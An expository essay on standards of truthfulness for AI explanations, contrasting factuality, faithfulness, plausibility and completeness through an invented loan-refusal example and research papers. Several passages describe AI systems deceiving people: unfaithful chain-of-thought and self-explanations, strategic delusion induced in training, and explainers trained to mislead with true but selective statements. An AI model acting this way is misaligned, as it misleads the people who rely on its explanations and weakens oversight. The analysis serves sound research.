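# Truthfulness as a standard for AI explanations: factuality, faithfulness and misleading framing

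## What AI explanations describe and how they can mislead

Machine-learning systems help decide who gets a loan, which advertisements a person sees and which film a streaming service recommends, and chatbots answer questions on almost any subject. People who receive these decisions and answers often want to know the reason for them. An AI explanation is the account, in words or numbers, that the system or its operator gives them. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that develops methods for producing such accounts. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, it became a formal field with a 2016 programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They think the field has since run into serious trouble.

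That trouble arises partly because "explanation" can mean two different things, and evidence that an explanation of one kind is true may be irrelevant to whether one of the other kind is.

### Explaining a subject and explaining a system

A subject explanation is about something in the world, such as why an answer is correct or how a loan works. A system explanation is about why or how an AI system produced its output. Anyone with a good textbook can check many subject explanations, but checking a system explanation requires finding out what happened inside the system.

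A correct explanation of a subject is easily mistaken for an account of how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, imagine someone asking a language model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. (A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of text, and chatbots run on such models.) A typical reply adds the squares of the legs to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the root to get 13, and gives the perimeter as 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. These steps explain the geometry correctly, but a reader can't tell from them whether the model arrived at 30 that way. If the prompt also contains a wrong hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy 32 into its last step and never mention the hint. A reader would then see an addition error, when the cause was the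 hint in the prompt.

That variation is hypothetical, but Barez and colleagues also recount a real case, which Lindsey and colleagues found by tracing the internal computation of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition features with something closer to a lookup table, which handled sums like "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The reply gives a correct way to add the numbers, but it leaves out the lookup table the model used.

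Afroogh and colleagues give the example of LIME, a popular XAI tool, marking "age" as important in a loan decision. This result describes the model and doesn't show whether age makes anyone a worse borrower. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) adds a reason why people miss this. The relations between an applicant's details and the model's decision are correct by definition, as a description of the model, but getting a loan and repaying one are different outcomes, and the causes of repayment are outside the model. A lender can use the word "because" when explaining either outcome, which hides the difference.

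### Where explanations come from, and where they end up

Many system explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after the output, often with a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the simpler one. So the simpler model either departs from the original or follows it to an unknown degree.

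Feature attribution is a common form of post-hoc explanation. It gives each input, such as age or income, a number for how much that input contributed to the output. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, works this way. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP and also covers counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation points to a nearby case with a different result. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved them if their savings had been a certain amount higher.

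Language models have introduced explanations in ordinary prose. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, like the triangle solution above. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique of eliciting these steps with worked examples in the prompt, to get better answers to hard problems. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cautions that chains of thought represent the model's reasoning incompletely, but argues that they are still worth reading for signs of danger.

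A chain of thought can look like a system explanation whether or not it is a good one, and some researchers rely on it as one. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on the technique and counted 217 whose central claims depended on the chain reflecting the model's internal computation. The automatic sorting may have made the count inexact, but the practice is clearly not rare. A model can also write about its output afterwards, in reply to a question, as in the case of 36 and 59. A self-explanation is any system explanation that a language model writes about its own output.

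An explanation from any source shapes the reader's mental model, the working picture a person uses to predict how something will behave. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) takes this idea from cognitive psychology and cites the psychologist Johnson-Laird, who held that understanding a phenomenon means having a working model of it in mind. On this view, checking that each sentence of an explanation is correct isn't enough, because readers can still build a wrong model from correct sentences, and they will act on that model.

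### An invented case: the refused loan

In this invented example, a lender scores loan applicants with a model that only adds and subtracts points. One applicant starts at 620 points. The model subtracts 45 for her postcode and 5 for one missed payment, which leaves 570. The threshold for approval is 600, so the lender refuses her. Her income is low for the loan she wants, but the model does not use income.

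| Situation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 620 − 45 − 5 = 570 | Refused |
| No missed payment | 620 − 45 = 575 | Refused |
| No deduction for the postcode | 620 − 5 = 615 | Approved |
| Higher income, all else the same | 620 − 45 − 5 = 570 | Refused |

The postcode alone is enough to sink the application, and the missed payment alone is not. The applicant knows none of this. She asks why the lender turned her down, and the lender could send her any of four explanations:

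- **(A)** "You missed three payments."
- **(B)** "You were refused because your income is low for this loan."
- **(C)** "A missed payment lowered your score."
- **(D)** "You started at 620 points. We took off 45 for your postcode and 5 for one missed payment. That left 570, which is 30 below the 600 you needed."

Explanation A is false, since her payment record shows that she missed one payment. This is the most familiar kind of error and in some ways the least troublesome, because she knows her own history and can send the lender a bank statement. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) gives a similar made-up example. A recommender suggests *The Bourne Identity* to someone who liked *Casino Royale*, explaining that it is "also in Paris". A viewer who knows both films can spot the mistake.

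She has no such remedy with B. Her payslip confirms that her income is low. The error is in the word "because", and her own papers can't reveal it, since the evidence is in the lender's model. If she believes the lender, she may spend a year working towards a raise, apply again and score 570 again. B's wording is also realistic. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" from the list of acceptable reasons on a sample form in US credit regulations. A lender whose model weighs income could give that reason in good faith.

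Maes and colleagues also illustrate this failure with a film example. The system recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people who liked James Bond films also liked it, but the explanation it shows the viewer gives the film's spy hero as the reason. The film does have a spy hero, but the system didn't use that fact to choose it.

B could fairly be called another false statement, because its claim about the model is wrong. Separating it from A is still useful in practice, because a person who checks B against everything known about the applicant will find no error.

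Explanation C is accurate even when checked against the model. She did miss a payment, and it lowered her score by 5 points. But she asked why the lender refused her, so she will probably assume that the one reason it gives made the difference, and conclude that paying on time would have got her the loan. In fact, she would have scored 575 and still been refused. The lender mentioned the one deduction within her control and left out the postcode, which she can change only by moving house. Barocas and colleagues argue that an explanation built around the features that are easiest to change can hide that a decision depended on something the person cannot change, and leave her believing that she could have controlled the outcome. The usual form of credit notices makes this worse, since lenders often give neither the size nor the direction of the change that would have helped. Under the official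 interpretation of the US rules, for example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

### The same failures outside the example

Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button produced explanations much like B and C on a large scale. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought their own advertisements, so they knew which attributes they had targeted, and collected the explanations Facebook gave to volunteers. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer. However many attributes the researchers had chosen, the explanation showed at most one, and Facebook appeared to pick the one that the most users shared. As in C, the explanation gave a real factor but left out more telling ones. An advertiser targeting a sensitive group could add a very common attribute and expect the explanation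 to show that one instead.

Facebook's ad explanations sometimes said "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and then listed attributes that Andreou and colleagues had never selected for their ads. They call such an explanation misleading rather than incorrect, because "may" stops short of claiming that the attributes were used.

The study had only 35 volunteers, mostly recruited among co-workers and families, but the researchers were testing Facebook's explanations, and one counterexample is enough to show that an explanation can be incomplete. The study's age is a bigger limitation, because Facebook's owner, Meta, has since let advertisers hand the choice of audience to an AI system called Advantage+. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) reports that, after this change, most ads for local businesses or events came with explanations that didn't mention location, and most ads on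 a specific interest came with generic explanations. The evidence is indirect, because Meta does not publish which ads use the system, but it suggests that the explanations have become less faithful to the targeting.

A true explanation can mislead even when nobody is being evasive. Günther and colleagues describe a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. Suppose the advice is formally correct, meaning that an otherwise identical applicant with $14,000 would get the loan. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being two years older and somewhat better paid makes no difference. Both assumptions may hold if the bank's model is simple, but either can fail if it is complicated, and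 she cannot tell from the explanation which kind of model the bank has.

This also bears on explanation D, which gives the applicant enough information to work out that punctual payment would have left her at 575 and that a different postcode could have brought her to 615. Her subtraction works only because the invented model is a plain sum. If the postcode deduction grew or shrank with the number of missed payments, the same figures could all be true and her subtraction would give wrong answers. D also doesn't explain how the lender decided to deduct 45 points for a postcode. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, complain that most XAI methods share this limit, explaining a model's outputs but not the data and design choices behind them. Because D is purely a system explanation, it gives no reason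 to think that people in her postcode repay less reliably, although she could easily read it that way.

### What a standard would have to exclude

Suppose a reviewer checks all four explanations against the applicant's file. Only A fails. If the reviewer then examines the model to see whether the factor in each explanation affected the score, B fails. A would pass this second check if the reviewer considered only the type of factor, since missed payments did affect the score. C passes both checks, however strictly the reviewer applies them. To find fault with C, the reviewer has to ask what the applicant would believe after reading it, for instance whether she would think that paying on time would have won her the loan. Experiments are needed to measure how often real readers draw that conclusion.

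*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) says that a broadly truthful system should, among other things, "avoid using true statements to mislead or misdirect", but acknowledges that this demand is so vague that it is hard to turn into a precise rule. A ban on false statements is easier to enforce, but it permits C and catches B only if somebody examines the model. A duty to disclose everything would stop C, but it would also stop D, which leaves out where the 45 points came from. What single standard would rule out A, B and C but still let the lender send D?

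## Narrow and broad truthfulness: two proposals

The broad truthfulness that Evans and colleagues hope for would exclude A, B and C. They list four marks of a "broadly truthful" system. It avoids lying. It avoids using true statements to mislead. It is clear, informative and mostly cooperative in conversation. And it is well calibrated and open about the limits of its knowledge. (A calibrated system is right about nine times in ten when it claims to be 90% sure.)

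Explanation C shows why this is hard to enforce. It uses a true statement to mislead and isn't very informative, but a lender could reply that letters are short and that it picked the one factor the applicant could do something about, so it is unclear whether C breaches the standard. Evans and colleagues argue that under a standard this vague, developers don't know what they have to do, outsiders can't tell when a system has fallen short, and nobody can set up a fair institution to judge disputes.

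They therefore choose a narrower target: AI systems should avoid stating falsehoods. Under this standard, it doesn't matter why a system made a statement or how any particular listener reacted to it. The system almost never has to disclose anything, because it can always stay silent. C can pass because the standard leaves these things out.

### Negligent falsehoods

A ban on falsehoods needs a judge who knows what is false, and on many questions no such judge exists. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that judges look for statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and penalise only those where an AI system could feasibly have recognised the problem. They call these statements negligent falsehoods. The acceptable likelihood of falsehood depends on the setting and on how confident the system sounded, so a statement that is probably true can still fail if the system presented it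 as certain.

Negligence depends on the information the system had, how well current AI understands the topic and the standards of evidence in that field. If a credit agency had wrongly reported three missed payments and the lender had no reason to doubt it, explanation A would be false but not negligent. The lender has no such excuse for B, because it has the facts about its model on its own computers. Letting a chatbot write B without access to the model wouldn't excuse the lender. If an owner should have given a system some information and didn't, Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold the owner responsible as if the system had "knowingly" made the false statement.

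Someone still has to decide what a system could feasibly have recognised, and one method is to compare it with other systems. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI salesman claiming that its hats block almost all UV light, when they block only UVB. The claim is negligent if almost every other hat-selling AI would answer more truthfully or admit that it didn't know. Judging each system by its own abilities would be a mistake, because companies could then escape blame by deploying weak ones. But the comparison fails if every hat-selling system has the same reason to exaggerate. As an alternative, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold.

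Scoring a statement requires deciding what it claims. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height but false if it refers to volume. Evans and colleagues would score each reading separately and weight it by how likely a listener is to adopt it, so even the narrow standard can lower C's score. Suppose 70 out of 100 applicants who asked why the lender refused them would read C as claiming that the missed payment decided the matter, and the other 30 would read it literally. If the false reading scores 0 and the literal one 1, C gets 0.3, which may well be below the threshold.

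The lender can meet this standard by adding a second sentence: "A missed payment lowered your score. Other factors also played a part." Most readers will then understand what the letter claims, but many may still conclude that they mainly need to pay on time. Weighting the readings accounts for what people think a sentence means, but not for what they wrongly infer from a sentence they have understood.

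### Why truthfulness and not honesty

It might seem simpler to require AI systems to say only what they believe. Evans and colleagues separate three properties, which in their strictest form are:

- **Truthful:** for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Undeluded:** for every statement S, if the system believes S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S.

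An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, since it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness, because an honest system can have false beliefs. A system that believes nothing and says nothing counts as honest, undeluded and truthful, so developers also need to aim for one that answers questions. Because no system that says much is always right, Evans and colleagues in practice call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods and especially avoids negligent ones. They reserve "honest" for systems that never assert what they don't believe.

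They argue against relying on honesty, first because it is hard to check. It is unclear what beliefs, if any, language models like GPT-3 have, and a developer who wanted to deceive people could build a system so opaque that nobody could identify its beliefs. Responsibility can also be hard to assign in a large organisation. If a spokesperson repeats in good faith something her colleagues know to be false, the company has arguably lied although she hasn't. A network of AI components could similarly mislead people even if no single component was dishonest.

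Evans and colleagues describe a stranger problem, which they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system for a false statement and also for honesty, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. A developer could even induce the delusion deliberately, and switch it on only when it would mislead customers without hampering the system's other work. A truthfulness standard avoids this problem because a judge compares the statement with the world rather than with the system's beliefs. Evans and colleagues would still test for honesty when certifying a system, because if its statements always match its beliefs, its rare falsehoods are less likely to be ones it chose for their harmful effect.

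### Asking the system whether it misled you

The narrow standard has no general rule against C, but Evans and colleagues think people could use a narrowly truthful system to expose explanations like it. In "truthfulness amplification", a user questions the system about its earlier statement, for example by asking whether a trusted third party would call it misleading. They imagine a firm of "AI Auditors" with a long public record of such judgements. A user could ask whether the Auditors would say that the system had misled her in the past three minutes. Given that record, one answer would be clearly true and the other negligently false. The user thus replaces the hard question of whether C is misleading with a yes-or-no prediction that a judge of false statements can assess.

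Our loan applicant could ask a simpler question, "Would I have got the loan if I had paid on time?" A truthful system must answer no, or decline to answer, which ought to make her suspicious. That one question is enough to correct the misleading impression, but only if she thinks to ask it and the lender has given her a system that can reply, not just a printed letter. Evaluators could ask some of these questions for her. Evans and colleagues suggest an algorithm that automatically asks a system follow-up questions to test whether it ever lies to defend an earlier mistake.

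Amplification works less well for explanations of the system itself. A reply to "Is that everything you know about the topic?" is what Evans and colleagues call a self-regarding statement. Until researchers have reliable tools for looking inside AI systems, evaluators can judge such a statement only from indirect evidence, such as whether the system behaves as it claims to. Evans and colleagues expect that this evidence will often be insufficient. The invented loan model is an easy case because anyone with access to it can do the sum. But if a user asks a language model whether its self-explanation was misleading, the reply may be another self-explanation that is no easier to check than the first.

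### Could a narrow standard make things worse?

Critics of the narrow standard worry about systems that are rewarded for misleading people. Suppose a lender trains its letter-writing system to minimise complaints, and letters like B work well because applicants blame their income and don't complain. A ban on falsehoods rules out B, but the training still rewards letters that prevent complaints, and C may do that just as well. If so, applicants are no better informed even though the lender has stopped sending false letters.

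A narrow standard of truthfulness could even leave people worse off. If certifying a system as truthful leads people to trust everything it writes, they will be less wary of the misleading statements that the standard still allows. Without the standard, they would at least notice some crude falsehoods and learn to be careful. This argument doesn't show that the harm is likely, only that it is possible.

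The critics also expect follow-up questions to help less. The applicant can ask about a particular gap only if she suspects it, and a system that knows her well might predict when she will ask and mislead her only when she won't. Someone must also decide which wrong impressions matter, since almost any short description of a complicated thing improves some of the reader's guesses and worsens others.

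Evans and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that a system restricted to easily verified truths could still cherry-pick its evidence, and that AI will get better at misleading people without violating any fixed rule. Their remedies are follow-up questions and a standard that becomes stricter over time. A related worry, about the risks of greater trust in AI, came up when Cotton-Barratt and Evans (2021) and their co-authors answered readers' questions in *AMA on Truthful AI*. One reply called the danger real, but put the burden of proof on anyone who would leave a problem unsolved for fear of complacency. It added that it is usually better to fix the problem and then deal with the new one. Another reply doubted that people would learn to distrust AI if nobody set a standard. It argued that developers have reason to make systems fairly reliable on uncontroversial topics, since systems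 that constantly utter blatant falsehoods aren't very useful, and that human charlatans keep devoted followers despite saying false things all the time.

These replies persuasively defend having a rule against falsehoods, but they don't deal with the lender whose training still rewards C. Neither remedy in the paper reliably solves that problem either. Stricter thresholds for falsehood won't catch a letter that contains no falsehoods, and whether follow-up questions help depends on who asks them.

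### A definition made for explanations

Maes and colleagues try to make the broad notion precise for one purpose. They study explanations that language models write to tell users of recommender systems why the system suggested an item or how the system works. They define an explanation as misleading when it is both inaccurate and persuasive, so a silly, inaccurate explanation that convinces nobody is not misleading.

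Maes and colleagues define an inaccurate explanation as one that falls short of broad truthfulness, which for them consists of factuality and faithfulness. Factuality means avoiding falsehoods. They equate it with the narrow truthfulness of Evans and colleagues and note that other authors use other names for it, including "veracity". Faithfulness is the match between statements and "the underlying beliefs or processes". It also covers framing, since Maes and colleagues want it to prevent explanations that leave the user with an incorrect mental model.

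They divide faithfulness into sincerity and transparency. An explanation is sincere if it is consistent with what the system recommends, and transparent if it gives real insight into how the system works. Neither requires an exhaustive explanation. A writer may leave out inessential information, which is why explanation D passes.

This list differs from the four marks. It doesn't include calibration as a separate item, although Maes and colleagues want an explanation that only approximates an opaque system to state that it is an approximation. They also want an explanation of a single recommendation to state how far it applies to the rest of the system, because a user who learns why one film was recommended may assume that all the others were recommended for the same reason.

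They apply the definition to two film examples. They classify the explanation that attributes the recommendation of *The Bourne Identity* to its spy hero as unfaithful, because the system used collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar tastes liked. Their corrected version is that people who liked spy action films such as James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* also liked this one. This describes the method correctly, but mentioning spies could still make a reader think the system uses plots. A company might also deliberately choose the wrong kind of explanation, for instance to make its system seem more advanced or more respectful of privacy.

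The second system is content-based, so it compares the films' features. Maes and colleagues classify its claim that the film is "also in Paris", like *Casino Royale*, as a factual error. Their corrected explanation instead says that both are action-packed spy films with famous actors, which is true. But elsewhere in the paper they say that the system in this example misidentifies the key drivers of its recommendation because it gives too much weight to the user's latest message, which is a complaint about faithfulness. If the recommender had matched the films on their casts, a true statement about Paris would still have been the wrong explanation. Likewise, the corrected explanation is faithful only if the recommender used the features it lists.

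### What they would measure

Maes and colleagues treat misleadingness as a gap between how a system objectively works and how its users perceive it, so they propose to measure both. The paper is a research agenda and reports no measurements of its own.

For factuality, they suggest a fact-checking program that splits an explanation into statements and reports the proportion that are true. They also mention perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model would be to produce a given text, but note that researchers have criticised it as unreliable. One problem is that a language model may be very likely to produce a popular misconception.

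As Evans and colleagues had already pointed out, a system scored on the proportion of its claims that are false can improve its score by adding obvious truths. A lender could add nine correct details of the applicant's account to B, and 90% of the claims would then be true. Evans and colleagues suggest counting each claim's error as (1 − accuracy) raised to some power *a*, so that severe falsehoods weigh more. With *a* = 1, four claims that are each 0.75 accurate count as much as one complete falsehood, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. With *a* = 2, they count only a quarter as much, because 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. This makes it harder for many small inaccuracies to outweigh a serious one, but it doesn't address C, which may contain no inaccuracies.

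Maes and colleagues list several existing proxies for faithfulness. One checks whether the inputs that mattered most to the recommender also matter in the explanation. Another counts the user interactions in the training data that support the explanation. The first proxy does quite well on the loan example, where the model made two deductions worth 50 points in total. D includes both deductions and B includes neither. C includes only the one worth 5 points, so a measure that weights inputs by their effect would give it a low score. A would get the same low score because it includes the same factor as C, but with the wrong number. The test for faithfulness therefore needs a test for factuality beside it.

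To measure persuasion, Maes and colleagues propose questionnaires, interviews and an "acceptance ratio", the change in how often people choose an item after seeing the explanation. The ratio is not enough on its own, because a good explanation also raises acceptance when it helps someone recognise a film she will enjoy, and a film can be a fine choice even if the explanation for it was invented. They also write that an inaccurate explanation becomes misleading when it persuades the user to accept a *flawed* recommendation. By that wording, the false story about spy heroes misleads only viewers who get a bad film. A refused loan applicant has no recommendation to accept, so the useful things to measure are whether she believes the explanation and what she thinks would have won her the loan.

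### The four loan explanations

The table below applies both proposals to the lender's letters. An explanation counts as "persuasive" if the applicant believes it. As in the film examples, B counts as factual because her income really is low.

| Explanation | Negligent falsehood? | Factual? | Faithful? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three missed payments | Yes | No | No | No, she knows her own record |
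| B: low income | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C: a missed payment lowered the score | Depends on the reading | Yes | No, it omits the postcode | Yes |
| D: both deductions and the threshold | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Under broad truthfulness, A, B and C fail and D passes, as the last section required. This improves on the narrow standard, which is undecided about C. A is also a counterexample to a claim in the paper. Maes and colleagues call broad truthfulness a *necessary* condition for avoiding misleading explanations, but they define misleading as inaccurate and persuasive. A fails broad truthfulness, yet it isn't misleading by that definition because it is unbelievable. Broad truthfulness is therefore sufficient for avoiding misleading explanations, but not necessary. A lender shouldn't get credit for an error just because the applicant caught it, so it makes sense to require broad truthfulness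 whether or not anyone is persuaded.

The verdicts on C and D depend heavily on the word "essential", because both letters leave something out. C omits the postcode, and D omits the reason for deducting 45 points for it. Maes and colleagues give no test for which omissions matter. An obvious test in this example is whether the missing fact would change the applicant's view of what decided her case. Only C's omission would do that. If she had asked whether the lender's model was fair, D's omission would matter a great deal.

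### Is an unfaithful explanation simply false?

The table lists B as both a negligent falsehood and factual, which is a contradiction if factuality is the same thing as narrow truthfulness. B's claim about the lender's model is false, and the model is part of the world. Likewise, "we recommend this film because it has a spy protagonist" is a false statement about why the system recommended the film. By the definition that Maes and colleagues borrow, their example of unfaithfulness is therefore also a factual error.

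An explanation that makes an explicit claim about the process behind a system's output is false if it is unfaithful to that process. Evans and colleagues in effect take this view, since they judge a system's statements about itself as true or false like any others, though they expect the evidence to be harder to get. A standard that forbids negligent falsehoods therefore already forbids many unfaithful explanations, at least where somebody can look inside the model.

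It doesn't forbid all of them. Read literally, C makes no false claim about the model, but it is unfaithful because of what it omits. Other explanations imply a process without describing one. For example, a streaming service could drop the word "because" and print "Has a spy hero" under the heading "Recommended for you". Every word would be true, but the viewer would probably still take it as the reason. It can also be unclear which claim a sentence makes. Evans and colleagues discuss "I think the sun is bright today", which could be about the sun or about the speaker's opinion. They would read it as a claim about the sun if users can't learn to tell the difference, unless the system has clearly ruled that reading out. If a judge treats a worked solution to a geometry problem the same way, as a claim about triangles, the solution can pass as true however the language model got the answer.

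Faithfulness and factuality are therefore better described as overlapping than as one containing the other. Both names are still useful, because a reviewer who hears only that an explanation is "factual" doesn't know whether anyone checked it against the lender's model.

### Beliefs and processes can come apart

Maes and colleagues use faithfulness to mean a match with underlying "beliefs or processes", as if matching one meant matching the other. Suppose the lender's chatbot has a staff manual that lists low income as the reason for most refusals. It writes B and, in whatever sense a chatbot can believe things, believes B. The explanation matches the chatbot's belief but misdescribes the scoring model. This could happen in practice because the language model that explains a recommendation is often a separate program from the recommender. The "underlying beliefs" would then be the explainer's,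 and the "underlying processes" the recommender's.

A model's explanation can also be unfaithful without being dishonest. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, it may have had an accurate record of its own method and misreported it, or it may have had no such record and described how people usually add. The reply is unfaithful in either case, but it would be dishonest only in the first. Evans and colleagues hope that a good method of ascribing beliefs to a system would tie them to the computations that cause its behaviour. Even then, a system's belief *about* those computations could be wrong, just as people are sometimes wrong about why they did something.

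Writers can easily avoid the confusion by using "honesty" for an explanation's match with beliefs and "faithfulness" for its match with the process. Honesty is not a substitute for faithfulness, because a chatbot's sincerity doesn't help an applicant who spends a year trying to raise her income after an unfaithful explanation.

### Misleading framing with no process to misdescribe

Maes and colleagues classify framing under faithfulness, which works for explanations of recommendations. C misleads the applicant about the lender's model, so we can compare her mental model with the real one and see what went wrong.

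Suppose someone asks a chatbot how the length of a loan affects its cost, and it replies that a longer term makes the loan easier to afford because the monthly payments are lower. The reply is right about the payments. On a $10,000 loan at 6% a year, the borrower pays about $304 a month over three years and about $193 a month over five. But the total interest rises from about $952 to about $1,600, and a borrower who hears only about the payments may conclude that the longer loan is cheaper.

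This is misleading framing in a subject explanation, but the reply makes no claim about how the chatbot works, so it is hard to say which process it misdescribes. The borrower is equally misled whether the chatbot considered the total interest and left it out or the interest played no part in its answer. A perfect account of the chatbot's computation wouldn't correct her mistake about loans. Maes and colleagues wrote about recommender systems and didn't claim to cover this case, but a general standard for AI explanations has to. Evans and colleagues' separate mark, avoiding the use of true statements to mislead, does cover it, because it doesn't depend on any match with an internal process. A judge applying that mark would compare what the borrower concludes with the full cost of the loan and, for explanation C, what the applicant concludes with the lender's scoring model.

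## Veracity, faithfulness, plausibility and completeness

Maes and colleagues list "veracity" as another name for factuality, but *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for how truthfully an explanation reflects the model behind a decision. Someone who hears that explanation B has high veracity therefore can't tell whether a reviewer checked it against the applicant's payslip or the lender's model.

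"Truthfulness" is just as ambiguous. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, defines it as the factual correctness of what a model states and treats faithfulness separately. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) uses truthfulness and faithfulness interchangeably to mean accuracy about the model's decision process. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) lists both words as synonyms of "fidelity". Choi, Park and colleagues use "Veracity" in another sense, for a measure of the quality of recommender explanations that has fidelity as one of its two dimensions.

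Much of the confusion clears up once we ask whether an explanation has to match the world, the system, or the reader's own sense of what is reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, judge how well an explanation matches the system in two ways. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system.

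The table applies these terms to the lender's letters. As before, it counts B as factual on the strength of the payslip.

| Term | Used this way by | Must match | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracity | Maes and colleagues | The world | B passes: her income is low |
| Veracity | Nourani and colleagues | The system | B fails: the model ignores income |
| Truthfulness | *Making Sense of the Unsensible* | The world | A fails: she missed one payment, not three |
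| Truthfulness or faithfulness | *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* | The system | B fails |
| Plausibility | Jacovi and Goldberg | The reader's sense of what is reasonable | B passes |
| Soundness | Kulesza and colleagues | The system, part by part | C passes |
| Completeness | Kulesza and colleagues | The system as a whole | C fails: it omits the postcode |

Researchers who all compare explanations with the system can still reach different verdicts. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), this is because the general requirement leaves several choices open, including what an explanation claims about the model and which comparisons bear on that claim. For Explanation C, for example, removing the missed payment raises the applicant's score from 570 to 575, so a reviewer comparing scores would conclude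 that the factor matters. A reviewer comparing decisions would conclude that it doesn't, because the lender refuses her either way. She asked about the decision, which is a reason to prefer the second comparison, but faithfulness alone doesn't require it.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many researchers don't distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, or don't state which one they are measuring. Some explanation programs, for example, learn by imitating human-written explanations. People will probably find the programs' output reasonable, but nothing in the training ties it to how the model made its decision.

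Training can make explanations more plausible but less faithful. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, imagine a self-driving car with a separate model that explains its actions. Passengers are happier to hear that the car stopped for a red light than because it had started to rain. If the explaining model learns from their reactions, it may say the car stopped for a red light even when a fault made it stop in the rain.

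A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because its reader has no reason to check it. If the lender told the applicant that it had refused her because her surname has seven letters, she would question the decision, but B gives her no reason to. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation, since the judge's belief has legal consequences. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that hid a bail model's unfairness increased 47 law students' trust in the model.

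An explanation that is faithful but implausible can be very useful. The applicant may find it absurd that her postcode lowered her score by 45 points, but she needs to know that it did. A developer who chooses explanation methods for their plausibility will tend to discard the ones that reveal such things. Yet many researchers evaluate methods this way. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a review of papers that introduced new XAI methods. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of the twelve criteria. A common measure is the overlap between the parts of an image or text that a method marks as important and the parts that people marked. This measures agreement with how a person would have decided, which may have little to do with how the model did.

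That paper also calls plausible explanations of wrong decisions misleading, even when they match the model. Suppose a model refuses a man who would have repaid his loan, and the lender correctly gives his missed payments as the reason. A loan officer who reviews the case finds the reason sensible and lets the refusal stand. The officer understands why the model refused the man but wrongly believes he would not have repaid. The explanation is a good system explanation, and it misleads only because the officer also treats it as a subject explanation.

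Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers not to use human judgements of an explanation's quality to test its faithfulness, because plausibility is easy to mistake for faithfulness. People who could tell that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

They also argue that an explanation can help people do a task without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will trust the word highlights more because they look better, and so will make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers. The case is contrived, but any link between plausible explanations and correct answers would improve users' results in the same way.

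Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect perfect faithfulness either. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model somewhere, and a determined critic can nearly always find where. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of input. That seems right for practical purposes, though someone still has to decide how faithful an explanation needs to be in each case.

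### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

Kulesza and colleagues describe soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". A developer gives up soundness by explaining a complicated model with a simple rule, and completeness by describing only some of the model's reasons. C is sound but incomplete. D is sound and covers everything that went into the score, but not how the lender built the model.

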